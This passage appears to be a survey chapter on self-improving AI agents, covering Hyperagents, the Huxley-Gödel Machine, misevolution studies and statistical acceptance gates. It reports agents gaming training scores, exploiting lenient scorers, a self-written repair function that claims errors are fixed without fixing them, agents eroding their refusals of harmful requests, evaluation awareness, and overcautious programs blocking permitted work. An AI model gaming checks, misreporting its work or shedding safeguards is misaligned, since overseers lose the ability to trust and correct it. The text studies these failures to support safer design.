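In the original system, people wrote the instructions that o1 used to look for improvements, and no agent could change them. Jenny Zhang and a partly different team removed this restriction in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They combined a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which changes agents, in a single editable program, so the meta agent can rewrite itself as well as the task agent. The first meta agent receives only a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code, along with the location of past results and the number of rounds left. The evaluator, the tasks, the language model, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the selection of parents remain fixed. The team's reasons for this include safety and the prevention of cheating.

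The meta agents built themselves tools for tracking progress. In one run, where the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the meta agent kept a file of notes, including a warning that the latest version had accepted 94 percent of the papers it reviewed because the previous change had overcorrected for harshness. Over five runs, median accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0 to 71 percent, though the starting value is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task reached 59 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. On coding, the new system did about as well as the old one.

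The best evidence that the improvement procedure itself improved comes from moving it to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. With the original meta agent held fixed for 50 rounds, the median score stayed at 0. With a meta agent that had developed on paper review and robotics, it reached 0.630. Moving only that meta agent, without its task agent, scored nearly as high, at 0.620. The advantage appears to be mostly a head start, because when both the original and the transferred system could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, they reached 0.610 and 0.640, which was not a significant difference.

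Zhang and colleagues also tried letting the agents rewrite the rule for selecting parents, starting from random choice. The average test score on two tasks was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the rule that people had designed. None of these differences was significant. In every run the agents arrived at a known method that balances high scores against rarely tried options. However, the most recent agent in the archive selects all the parents, and the archive admits any agent that works, so a single bad change could misdirect the next round. *Hyperagents* lists editable evaluation as another direction for later work. That would be a much larger step, because the design has no equivalent of Milawa's Level 1.

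Even with a fixed evaluator, the agents can learn to exploit the tasks that guide the search. Zhang and colleagues withhold the final test tasks from the agents, and note that this prevents direct leaks but doesn't stop the agents from gaming the training score. A later system, *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), keeps the hyperagents' selection rule but predicts what a change will do before testing it. A bad prediction may cause the system to miss a good change, but it still judges changes by the same kind of test.

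An agent's average score can rise even as it starts failing tasks it used to solve. In *Beneath the Surface*, outside researchers Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the hyperagent method and three others on 97 banking tasks and 89 command-line tasks. They started each method from two agents and had the sixteen resulting agents attempt every task eight times. The hyperagent method raised the average success rate in all four of its cases, by 1.8 to 6.6 points. But all sixteen agents failed every attempt at some tasks that their starting agent had solved at least once. In one hyperagent case, the average rose by 5.2 points while the agent lost ten tasks and gained thirteen.

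Some of these losses must be due to chance. An agent with a 10 percent chance of solving a task will solve it at least once in eight attempts only 57 percent of the time, so even an unchanged agent would appear to gain and lose such tasks. Still, a gate based only on the average score cannot protect any particular ability. Requiring a candidate to keep every old success may not solve this, since Wang and colleagues found that stricter admission can discard useful agents. They also found that the highest-scoring agent was not the most productive parent in any of the four groups they tested, which is evidence against assuming that a better score means a greater capacity for self-improvement.

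*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) separates the agent from its checker more strictly. Its research agent may rewrite its prompts, tools, stored lessons and its meta agent's procedure, but it cannot write to the kernel, a program that holds the scorers, the private test data, the archive and the gate. The kernel records tool calls itself, so the agent could not hide them by changing its own log format. The kernel admits a change only if the change touches no protected file, performance drops by no more than 0.03 on each of two sets of tasks, and the cost is at most 1.5 times the incumbent's. It sends changes that gain more than 0.3 to a person for review, because such a large gain may be a sign of cheating. One gap is that the cost limit is relative to the incumbent's cost, so five accepted changes, each at the limit, would make the agent 7.6 times as expensive as it was at the start.

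There is little evidence so far of how well this gate works. Ganesan reports one attempt by the system to adopt a set of lessons it had written for itself, which the kernel rejected on cost. Agents working on research problems exploited the system's lenient scorers on four occasions, usually within a single iteration, even though they could not edit the scorers. In three further runs, an agent also wrote the scorer, which had to pass calibration on known cases and an audit by another agent. A third agent checked the final result without seeing the scorer. In one of these runs the score pointed in the wrong direction, and none of the checks caught the error.

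## The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates the long-run value of a change

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high benchmark scores, on the assumption that an agent that solves more coding tasks will also write better changes to itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this assumption holds only weakly. The team, which includes Schmidhuber, released the paper in October 2025. Their system also keeps an archive of agents, but it chooses parents by how well their descendants have done. The team wants to recover the long-run comparison that was lost in the move to testing. A Gödel machine's target theorem compares whole futures, including all later rewrites, while a benchmark score describes only the current agent.

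### Measuring the mismatch

Wang and colleagues ran the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which always modifies the best-scoring agent so far. For every agent in the family tree each run produced, they took the highest success rate among its descendants, excluding the agent itself. They calculated the correlation between this rate and the number each system uses to choose parents, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. The weighted correlations give more influence to agents with more test results.

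| Number used to choose parents | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA: the agent's own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin: the agent's own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley: the pooled score of its descendants | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

A correlation of 0.285 means an agent's score accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in how good its best descendant is. Wang and colleagues call this gap the Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch. Their measure has a large advantage in three of the four columns and a modest one in the unweighted SWE-bench figures.

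The measure pools the results of an agent's descendants, so it would normally include the result it is supposed to predict. To prevent this, the test left out the agent itself and the whole branch that contained its best descendant. The test shows whether results from some branches of a family predict how well another branch did. Making that prediction is easier than judging a new agent, which has no descendants yet.

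Noise may also partly explain why the correlations are weak. After ten tasks, an agent's measured success rate can easily be 15 points above or below its true rate by chance, which would weaken the correlations even if true ability perfectly predicted how well descendants perform. The best of many descendants also tends to score higher than the best of a few, so the correlations depend partly on how often the search chose each agent as a parent.

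An independent analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs, *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026), supports part of the claim. It found that children inherit most of a parent's score. In the main SWE-bench run, when parents' scores differed by 10 points, their children's scores differed by about 6.5 points. But the gain from each change did not grow with the parent's score, so better coders were not visibly better at improving themselves.

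He's results also suggest that pooling a family's results may help mainly because it measures inherited coding ability with less noise. This could be the case if agents hardly differ in how good their changes are. In He's simulation of the run, changes had no effect on average and selection favoured the lucky ones. The best simulated agent reached a median of 51 percent, against 50 percent in the real run. There was, however, a difference in how often a change left a working agent. Over the run, this share rose from 43 to 55 percent when agents edited themselves, and fell from 42 to 23 percent when the first agent made every edit.

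### Clade metaproductivity

In biology, a clade is a common ancestor together with all its descendants, and the system takes its name from Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades. The clade metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent *a* is the expected utility of the agent that the system would finally choose from *a*'s clade:

CMP(*T*, *a*) = E[ *U*(the agent chosen from the clade of *a* when the search ends) ]

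Here *T* is the tree so far, *U* is an agent's average success rate on the benchmark tasks, and E is the average over the ways the search may continue. The value depends on the search method and the remaining budget as well as the agent. If no budget remains, the value of an agent without children is its own success rate.

Suppose that a first agent has two children, A and B, which have two children each, and that all six have attempted 20 tasks.

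| Agent | Parent | Tasks solved | Own rate | Solved by whole clade | Clade rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First agent | 12 | 60% | 27 of 60 | 45% |
| A1 | A | 8 | 40% | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| A2 | A | 7 | 35% | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| B | First agent | 9 | 45% | 30 of 60 | 50% |
| B1 | B | 11 | 55% | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| B2 | B | 10 | 50% | 10 of 20 | 50% |

A has the highest score of the six, but both its children score lower than A, while both of B's children score higher than B. Suppose the measured rates are accurate, and that further search would find no descendant of A better than A, while the best descendant it found of B would score 70 percent on average. A's CMP is then 60 percent and B's is 70 percent, so B is the better parent even though it scores 15 points lower.

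Before either had children, the Darwin Gödel Machine would have chosen A about twice as often as B. Once the children exist, its rule is less short-sighted because it favours agents without children. B's family then has a combined weight of 1.25, against 0.69 for A's.

A high CMP does not by itself show that an agent is good at improving itself. An agent at 60 percent whose descendants all stay there has a higher CMP than one at 20 percent whose descendants climb to 50. Isolating the skill requires applying an earlier and a later improver to the same starting system with the same budget and comparing the results. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call this a swap test in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, and they found that only 4 of 26 studies claiming a better improvement procedure had made such a comparison. Wang and colleagues do not report one.

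### The simulation theorem

Wang and colleagues prove that access to a CMP oracle, an imaginary source that returns the exact value for any agent, is sufficient to implement a Gödel machine. The theorem rests on six assumptions:

- Only the utility of the final agent counts, and the machine earns no reward before the end.
- Utility is performance on evaluation tasks, and trials are repeatable. An agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it attempts the task or on what happened before.
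- The machine has a complete system of axioms and full knowledge of the utility function.
- The computing budget is finite and known.
- Proofs use none of the budget.
- Each self-modification uses exactly one unit of it.

The formal model adds further restrictions. At each step the machine is given only the current agent, its newest child and the remaining budget. It keeps one of the two agents, which then produces the next child. The machine can't return to an agent it has passed over, and the final agent has to be one of the last two.

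The proof rests on the fact that the final agent will belong to the clade of whichever agent the machine keeps. The expected final utility of keeping an agent therefore equals its CMP. If the current agent has a CMP of 60 and its child has a CMP of 63, the machine should adopt the child, even if the child scores lower today. If the values are equal, it keeps the current agent.

The theorem assumes away most of the difficulty. Schmidhuber's original machine has only one lifetime and spends part of it searching for proofs, whereas the theorem assumes that proofs take no time and trials can be repeated. It also assumes complete axioms, but these can at most be complete for the questions the machine has to answer, because Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system with a mechanical list of axioms and enough arithmetic can settle every statement.

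The oracle must also return the values for a machine that keeps choosing by those same values. Exact values for a different search method would show how to improve on that method, but would not generally identify the best choice. This matters because the Huxley-Gödel Machine learns from a tree grown by its own search method, which is quite different from choosing by the oracle's values.

### Estimating the value from a finite tree

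The real system has no oracle, so it estimates an agent's CMP by dividing the number of tasks its clade has solved by the number it has attempted. The table above shows these clade rates. The search then works as follows.

1. It creates a new agent if the tree has no more than *N*^0.6 agents, where *N* is the number of task attempts so far, and otherwise runs a test. This allows about 16 agents after 100 attempts and about 55 after 800.
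2. To choose a parent, it draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near its clade rate. The distribution is narrower for clades with more results. The agent with the highest draw edits a copy of its own code, and the copy joins the tree.
3. To choose an agent for testing, it makes similar draws from each agent's own results. The winner attempts one more task.
4. When the budget runs out, it returns the agent with the best cautious estimate, the 1st percentile of the range of plausible success rates.

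The random draws, a method called Thompson sampling, occasionally select agents whose estimates are uncertain. In the example, B's draw would beat A's about 70 percent of the time early in the search. The draws vary less as the budget runs down. The cautious final choice protects against picking an agent that was lucky on its first few tasks. An agent that solved 5 of 5 tasks has a 1st percentile of about 46 percent, so it ranks below one that solved 45 of 60, whose 1st percentile is about 60 percent.

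CMP concerns the best agent a clade will eventually contain, but the estimate averages over all the agents already in the clade. If one agent solves 80 percent of its tasks and nine relatives each solve 20 percent, testing them all equally gives an estimate of only 26 percent. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by testing promising agents more. With 60 attempts by the best agent and 5 by each of the others, the estimate rises to 54 percent.

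The system also has to estimate CMP, which concerns the future, from past results. A new agent has no descendants, so the system can judge it only by its own test results, the guide that the method was meant to improve on. Running tests in parallel adds a bias because easy tasks finish sooner. Wang and colleagues saw many agents solve their first ten tasks before their scores dropped quickly, an effect that had almost disappeared after 50 tasks.

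The theorem does not limit the harm from such errors. If every estimate were within 3 points of the true CMP, the agent with the highest estimate would be at most 6 points below the best. But Wang and colleagues do not prove such a limit, so the theorem gives a reason to estimate CMP but does not show how close the real system comes to a Gödel machine.

### Results and costs

Each system had 800 task attempts and began with the same agent, which solved 40.0 percent of a 60-task SWE-bench subset and 20.3 percent of a Polyglot subset.

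| System | SWE-bench subset | CPU-hours | Polyglot subset | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The whole comparison cost about $5,000. The saving in computing time is large, but some of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel. The Huxley-Gödel Machine beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by only about two tasks on each benchmark, and Wang and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs. They also changed the choice of parents, the testing schedule and the use of parallel running together, so we can't tell from the comparison how much CMP contributed.

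A larger run with 8,000 attempts on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks raised the success rate from 53.2 to 61.4 percent with GPT-5 mini as the model. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on the 207 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, that the search had not used. It solved 40.1 percent. With the same model, its starting agent solved 34.8 percent and SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, solved 39.6 percent. The gain over the starting agent is fair evidence of a general improvement, but the lead over SWE-agent is a single task. "Human-level" in the paper's title means that the agent, run with GPT-5, matched the best officially checked human-designed agent on SWE-bench Lite, though that agent used a different model.

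*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of the Huxley-Gödel Machine on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The method raised the Polyglot subset score from 50.8 to 77.9 percent in 200 attempts. However, the resulting agent scored 13.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, compared with 16.7 percent for the starting agent. An agent that the method had developed on SWE-bench transferred well to two other language models. Liu and colleagues were presenting a competing method and ran few repetitions, but the drop on SWE-bench Pro illustrates that CMP predicts success on the benchmark that supplies the scores, not necessarily on others.

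### A fixed score and what it leaves out

The theorem also requires the utility function to stay the same. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the evaluator change only between long stretches of the search, so that the analysis applies within each stretch. A new evaluator must do better than the old one on a fixed set of examples with known answers, and the system then erases every score that depended on the old one. In tests on the coding benchmark DeepSWE with GPT-6 Astra, a search using the Huxley-Gödel method reached 75.0 percent on unseen tasks and then stopped improving. Adding a code reviewer that evolved alongside the agents raised this to 82.1 percent. In a less technical account, *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), the same team explain that the fixed examples keep the evaluator from drifting but also limit it to what those examples can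 measure.

Even a perfect estimate of CMP would measure only *U*, which in the Huxley-Gödel Machine is the share of coding tasks solved. If one family of agents solves 62 percent but sometimes deletes a user's files, while another solves 60 percent and never does, the search ranks the first higher. Estimating long-run value can make this worse, because if removing a safeguard helps an agent's descendants score higher, the estimate counts all those later gains in favour of the removal.

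A Gödel machine has the same weakness, but it at least requires a proof before it changes itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine requires no proof and sets no limit on how often it may choose a worse agent over a better one. If designers added safety tests to *U*, coding gains could outweigh failures on those tests, just as gains can outweigh penalties in a Gödel machine, and rare failures would hardly affect the pooled average. Wang and colleagues relied on a sandbox for protection during the experiments, and they acknowledge that an agent able to rewrite itself may change in unexpected ways.

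Wang and colleagues published one change as an interesting example of an agent that carries out several self-modifications per instruction. The change includes a function for repairing errors automatically. When a software module is missing, the function only records that it "would attempt to install" it, then reports the error as resolved without repairing anything. They also found agents that stored records of their edits inside records of earlier edits, and describe the resulting files as "mind-bending" to read. Neither behavior lowers an agent's CMP unless it causes the agent or its descendants to solve fewer tasks.

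## Safety changes in self-evolving agents that are scored only on their tasks

A search that scores only solved tasks does nothing to preserve an agent's other qualities, but the agent won't necessarily lose them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured the safety of several self-evolving agents, which change themselves in response to experience, before and after the agents had improved at their tasks. They call harmful changes of this kind misevolution. These changes can occur in the weights of the agent's language model, its memory, its tools or its workflow (the order in which it calls the model and combines the answers).

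| What changed | System | Safety measure | Before | After | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Absolute Zero, 7B coding model | Safe answers to harmful requests | 70.5% | 63.5% | Pressure to optimise for the task |
| Model | Absolute Zero, 7B coding model | Refusal to write malware | 31.3% | 0.6% | Pressure to optimise for the task |
| Model | SEAgent | Unsafe computer actions completed | 39.5% | 55.3% | Forgetting of risks during training |
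| Memory | SE-Agent | Refusal to write malware | 99.4% | 54.4% | Uncritical reliance on past successes |
| Tools | Agents on eight language models | Unsafe creation or reuse of a tool | Not measured | 65.5% | Reuse of a tool in a more sensitive setting |
| Workflow | AFlow | Refusal to write malware | 36.3% | 5.6% | A selection step that prefers fuller answers |

Task scores rose in the meantime. Absolute Zero's 7B coding model went from 54.0 to 72.6 percent on a mathematics benchmark, SE-Agent from 46 to 60 percent on 50 software problems, and AFlow from 81.6 to 93.3 percent on short programming exercises. A gate that compared only these scores would have accepted all three changes.

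### How each change affected safety

Absolute Zero is a language model that sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. All four versions that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe, with their safety scores falling by 4.5 to 7.8 points on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The training problems and solutions were harmless, so the model did not learn the unsafe behavior from harmful examples.

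SEAgent practises using a computer on tasks that get harder as it improves. After training, the agent carried out a request to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, the kind of instruction that the original agent refused. It also became much worse at avoiding phishing websites. Its rate of unsafe actions fell from 44.4 to 12.5 percent in one category, the tests that websites use to keep out automated visitors. But the ten categories contain only 140 cases in total, so any one category's result could be due to chance.

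SE-Agent doesn't change its model but records strategies from past software tasks. After three rounds on 50 problems, these notes alone, included in its prompt, cut refusals of malware requests by almost half. Shao and colleagues also studied agents whose memory records how users rated earlier replies. In a medical agent's memory, reassuring users had earned 97 points out of 100 on average, and sending them to hospital had earned 5. Given this memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who had been shot to rest and breathe deeply. In one run of 40 such cases, the number of inappropriate replies ranged from 14 with GPT-5 to 39 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with none when the models had no such memory.

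The researchers wrote those memories themselves, so the result shows the effect of a skewed record but not how often agents build one. They therefore let a customer service agent accumulate its own memory over 100 simulated conversations. It behaved acceptably until it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then concluded that refunds earn high ratings, a case of objective hacking, and its safety fell sharply within ten conversations.

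Shao and colleagues tested how agents create and reuse tools by giving them 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in a pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and the agent could write a tool for it. In the second task, the archive might contain a file path designed to overwrite a system file. On average, the agents handled 65.5 percent of the second tasks unsafely, either because the tool was insecure or because they used a sound tool carelessly. The researchers did not compare this with agents that write new code each time, so we can't tell whether reusing tools made the agents less safe.

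They also gave agents 371 samples of popular software projects with hidden malicious code and asked them to package the projects as tools. The best model refused 7.3 percent of the time. However, they had told the agents to rely mainly on each project's description and use the code only as a check, which must have made the malicious code harder to notice. When the researchers asked the same model to assess safety first, it refused 69.0 percent of the time.

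AFlow searches for better workflows. After 20 rounds on programming exercises, its workflow generated three answers and had the model select one. The model tended to select the most detailed answer, which for a malware request is often the most dangerous. If each attempt had a 36.3 percent chance of refusal, the attempts were independent, and the model always selected an answer over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only 4.8 percent of requests. Real attempts are not independent, because a model refuses some requests far more reliably than others, but the calculation shows how a workflow could eliminate most refusals without any change in the model.

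### Whether self-modification is the cause

The experimental setup may account for part of these changes. Before any evolution, the same Qwen model refused 36.3 percent of malware requests in the workflow experiment and 46.3 percent in a memory experiment. SE-Agent's prompt also became longer and gained an instruction to use past strategies to complete the task. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes from the effect of the notes' content.

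In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents on seven language models collect experience from harmless tasks only, then measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests. On three benchmarks, the rate rose in all 21 comparisons, by between 1.8 and 14 points. To test whether longer prompts caused the increase, they replaced the experience with extra system instructions of the same length for five of the models. GPT-4o carried out 37 percent of harmful browser requests at the start, 51 percent with the experience and 38 percent with the extra instructions. In ten such comparisons, the extra instructions never changed the rate by more than 3.3 points, while the experience raised it by 2.6 to 16. This is good evidence that the content of the experience contributes to the increase, not just its length.

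Some of the increase reflects greater competence rather than less caution. Zhao and colleagues examined the cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour. In the household tasks, 18 to 39 percent of these switches, depending on the model, happened because the experience corrected the format of the agent's output. The original agent had been safe in those cases only because it couldn't complete the task.

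An experiment by Shao and colleagues suggests that ordinary fine-tuning, without any self-modification, can make a model less safe. They fine-tuned Absolute Zero's starting model directly on the system's correct solutions to harmless coding problems, without the self-play. The model's rate of safe answers on HarmBench fell from 70.5 to 52.25 percent, compared with 63.5 percent after self-play. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that optimisation pressure is the root cause. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a similar decline in three families of models, whose refusal rates fell from 96–99 percent to about 70–75 percent over 500 steps of self-evolution. Those figures compare each model with its own starting point, so they do not show whether other training would have had the same effect.

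*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) used a more direct control, pairing each self-evolving personal assistant with an identical one that could not update itself and giving both the same safety tests. The evolving agents failed 316 of 720 tests and the fixed agents failed none, but this contrast greatly exaggerates the difference because an automated search had revised the tests to find ones that only the evolving agent would fail. Across all the versions of the tests that the search produced, the evolving agents failed 32.2 percent and the fixed agents 24.2 percent, with 3,435 attempts each. This gap also comes from a search for failures, so it is not an estimate for normal use. Only the evolving agent failed on 514 versions, and only the fixed agent failed on 242. Some updates may therefore have prevented a failure, although chance could explain many of these cases.

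The safety loss in one round is a poor predictor of the loss over many rounds, because the measured declines were not steady. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, the refusal rate fell fastest in the first 200 steps and then levelled off. Zhao and colleagues saw unsafe behaviour rise early and then plateau, though safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. The customer service agent changed suddenly after a single event. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, calculates that a loss of 1 percent per generation compounds to about 40 percent after 50 generations, which is correct if the rate stays constant.

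A gate that checks only task scores does not detect the loss of safety, whatever its cause. The right remedy depends on the cause, because more safety training might restore a fine-tuned model's safety but would not remove a misleading note from an agent's memory.

### What a task score leaves unmeasured

Programming benchmarks don't contain harmful requests that an agent should refuse, so refusing never earns a point. SE-Agent's refusal of harmful requests fell by 45 points while its performance on software problems rose by 14, and its score included only the gain.

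A tool that an agent writes for itself can pass its task and still be insecure. One that unpacks archives passes if the files come out, even if a malicious archive could overwrite something. Das and colleagues found that agents allowed to change their tools and skills failed 55.8 percent of the selected safety tests, compared with 38.8 percent for agents that could change their operating instructions and 37.1 percent for those that could change their memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid private data only on request instead of by default. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes how an agent can complete a task by unsafe means and save the method as a reusable skill. Faulty tools are also hard to catch. A monitor that read one model's reasoning stopped about 90 percent of the harmful outputs that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 54.8 percent of those from changed tools,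 because the agent's reasoning can look harmless even when the tool is faulty.

**Behaviour outside the test distribution.** In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, had language models rewrite permission-checking programs to make them more efficient. A typical shortcut was to store the result of a permission check and repeat the check only when the version of the user's access token, a digital pass, changed. The rewritten programs had to pass a full set of safety tests. The researchers then added a rule that let someone higher up withdraw a permission without changing the token. Of the 24 programs optimised by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 then allowed forbidden actions. The original programs, which served as a control because they lacked the shortcuts, stayed correct under the same rule. Programs rewritten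 by Qwen3 Coder also stayed correct, while those rewritten by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to err by blocking permitted work.

If an agent fails dangerously in one task out of 500, a test on 60 tasks has an 89 percent chance of missing the problem. Averages can also hide failures that cluster in a few lines of descent. In one analysis by Zhang and colleagues, a gate with full safety tests left a safe program running in 96.8 percent of 432 selections. The 14 selections that left an unsafe program running all came from three lines of descent, where programs that had already failed the tests were kept running.

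A model that can recognise a test could behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that the best models of the time could distinguish test transcripts from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people. Szász and colleagues demonstrated the principle in a much simpler system, with networks that changed their behaviour in one computing environment. The misevolution experiments above do not measure whether self-modification makes such behaviour more common, so it remains possible in self-evolving agents, but there is no direct evidence for it.

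### Adding safety tests to the score

The obvious solution is to score agents on safety as well. The survey argues that selection removes whatever uses resources without earning reward, so an agent will tend to lose its safeguards unless its score includes them. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes adding a term to the training objective meant to maintain safety properties through every cycle of improvement.

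Simple repairs after evolution have restored some of the agents' lost safety. Extra safety training raised the safe-answer rate of one Absolute Zero model from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, close to its original 64.0. Telling SE-Agent to treat its notes only as references raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 percent without lowering its score on software problems. Adding a safety instruction to AFlow's selection step raised its refusal rate from 5.6 to 13.1 percent. None of these repairs fully restored the original level of safety, though none made safety a condition for adopting a change.

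Zhang and colleagues did make safety a condition, and their results are the best evidence for the reply. In their main experiment, they required every program to pass the current safety tests and ended with fully correct programs that still cost over 43 percent less to run, not counting the cost of testing. So safety and improvement can go together, at least where a computer can determine exactly which actions are forbidden. Making safety a requirement rather than a penalty also means that solving more tasks can't make up for failing it.

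A required test protects a system only if the gate applies it at the right times. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine's functions for selecting parents and maintaining the archive, together with parts of a similar system. After the permission rule changed, selection based on the old scores kept the same unsafe programs in use in 22 of 48 runs, although each of those archives contained a correct alternative. Retesting the archived programs removed all 22 failures on the original tests. Rejecting bad candidates doesn't make the system safe if the current program is also unsafe. In 14 cases where the current program and both candidates failed, keeping the current program never restored safety, while returning to the original program always did. Returning to the original works only if it still passes the latest tests. Otherwise, the system has to pause.

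Another problem with a safety test that contains only harmful requests is that an agent can get full marks by refusing everything. Zhao and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they added examples of refusals to agents' memories. The agents carried out fewer harmful requests but also completed fewer harmless tasks. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by also requiring programs to complete all permitted work.

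Optimising for a safety test can make it a worse measure of safety. A test is informative because safe agents usually pass it and unsafe ones usually fail. Suppose nearly all the harmful requests in a test contain one of thirty phrases. One agent considers what each request would lead to, and loses 3 points on its task score because it sometimes refuses legitimate work. Another refuses any request containing one of the phrases and loses no points. If both pass the safety test, a search that ranks them by task score will choose the second, though its passing is little evidence that it would refuse harmful requests worded differently. An agent that behaves safely only when it recognises a test would have the same advantage if safe behaviour lowers task scores. The agent that removed the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment reached a perfect score in much the same way.

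Researchers have rarely measured how quickly this happens to safety tests. After Zhang and colleagues updated the scores and continued the search, no program failed the tests that guided selection, but 3 of 48 were unsafe on independent tests. The search may have exploited gaps in the selection tests. But the runs with old scores also had three more failures on the independent tests than on the selection tests (25 against 22), so the selection tests may have covered too little from the start.

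Both explanations are reasons to keep some safety tests out of the search. Das and colleagues never showed their agents the safety results, because the feedback might have changed the agents' behaviour. Zhang and colleagues used one set of tests to select programs, another to decide which old version to restore, and a hidden set to measure the outcome. If a system keeps passing the first set while its failures on the hidden set increase, the first set is no longer a reliable measure of its safety. This comparison is useful only while the hidden results don't influence which candidates the system adopts.

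## Statistical Gödel Machines and TRUST, which bound the rate of bad changes

A gate can make mistakes even when its score measures the right thing. The simplest kind, a greedy gate, adopts every candidate that scores higher than the incumbent on some test tasks, but some candidates score higher by luck. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, ran a greedy gate for 30 rounds at a time on agents built from language models. On average, 45.59 percent of the changes it accepted did not raise the agent's score on held-out tasks. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several gates that use statistical tests to limit such mistakes. These gates require strong evidence that a change is useful, rather than a proof, and their designers calculate how often that evidence may be misleading.

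### Why a greedy gate accumulates errors

In one greedy run, where the agent wrote programs, a candidate changed a single instruction. The incumbent stopped as soon as it had a program in a readable form, while the candidate was to stop once its program seemed to pass the first example in the problem description. On 40 sampled problems the average score rose from 60.5 to 64.5 percent, so the gate accepted the change. But only six of the 40 scores had changed, four for the better and two for the worse. If each had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least four would have risen about a third of the time. On 300 held-out problems, the average score fell from 75.1 to 67.0 percent. One problem was to find the smallest and largest possible number of days off in a Martian year of *n* days. The candidate's program ignored incomplete weeks, so it was right for the first example, a year of 14 days,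 but wrong for the second, a year of two days.

Repeated attempts and picking the best of many candidates both make such accidents likely. If twenty agents can each solve half of all tasks, and each attempts 50 tasks, the best score will average about 63 percent. A greedy gate would let the agent with that score replace an equally good incumbent that had scored 50 percent.

Reusing test data adds a different error, because later candidates can adapt to the specific test tasks. Gao and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that answered questions from Wikipedia paragraphs. They used the same 20 questions in every round, both to suggest changes and to test them. After ten rounds, the score on those questions had risen by 24.4 points, while the score on 100 other questions had fallen by 2.2 points.

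One accepted change in that experiment stored the answer to a test question about a Lady Gaga album in the agent's memory. The agent then got that question right, but the word "album" in a new question about a South Korean band also triggered the memory. This changed how the agent selected evidence and made it drop a paragraph it needed. On the 100 other questions, the change made 13 scores worse and none better.

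### Evidence as winnings from a bet

The statistical gates in this group mostly rely on e-values, which are easiest to understand as a gambler's capital. Suppose the incumbent and the candidate attempt the same tasks, and the gambler starts with a capital of 1. Before each task, the gambler stakes 20 percent of the capital on the candidate. The capital is multiplied by 1.2 if only the candidate solves the task, is multiplied by 0.8 if only the incumbent solves it, and stays the same if both solve it or both fail.

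A candidate that is no better than the incumbent wins at most half of the decided tasks in the long run, so the game is fair at best and the gambler's average capital never exceeds 1. This makes the capital an e-value. Suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching 20. If the chance of reaching 20 were above 1 in 20, the average capital at the end would exceed 1, which is impossible. So if a gate accepts a candidate when the capital reaches 20, a candidate that is no better than the incumbent has at most a 5 percent chance of passing.

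After 30 wins and 10 losses, the capital is 1.2³⁰ × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 25.5, and the gate accepts the change. After 25 wins and 15 losses, it is about 3.4, so testing continues or the incumbent stays.

The gate can check the capital after every task and stop at any time, because the 5 percent limit applies to the whole game. An ordinary significance test requires the number of tasks to be fixed in advance. A tester who instead keeps checking until the result looks good will approve too many worthless candidates.

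The size of the stake affects which improvements the gate can detect. A candidate that wins 55 percent of the decided tasks is better, but at a stake of 20 percent the gambler's capital tends to shrink slightly, because a loss removes more than a win restores. The gate may therefore never accept the candidate, however many tasks it attempts. With a smaller stake, the gate would eventually detect the improvement, but it would need more tasks.

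### A budget for all attempts together

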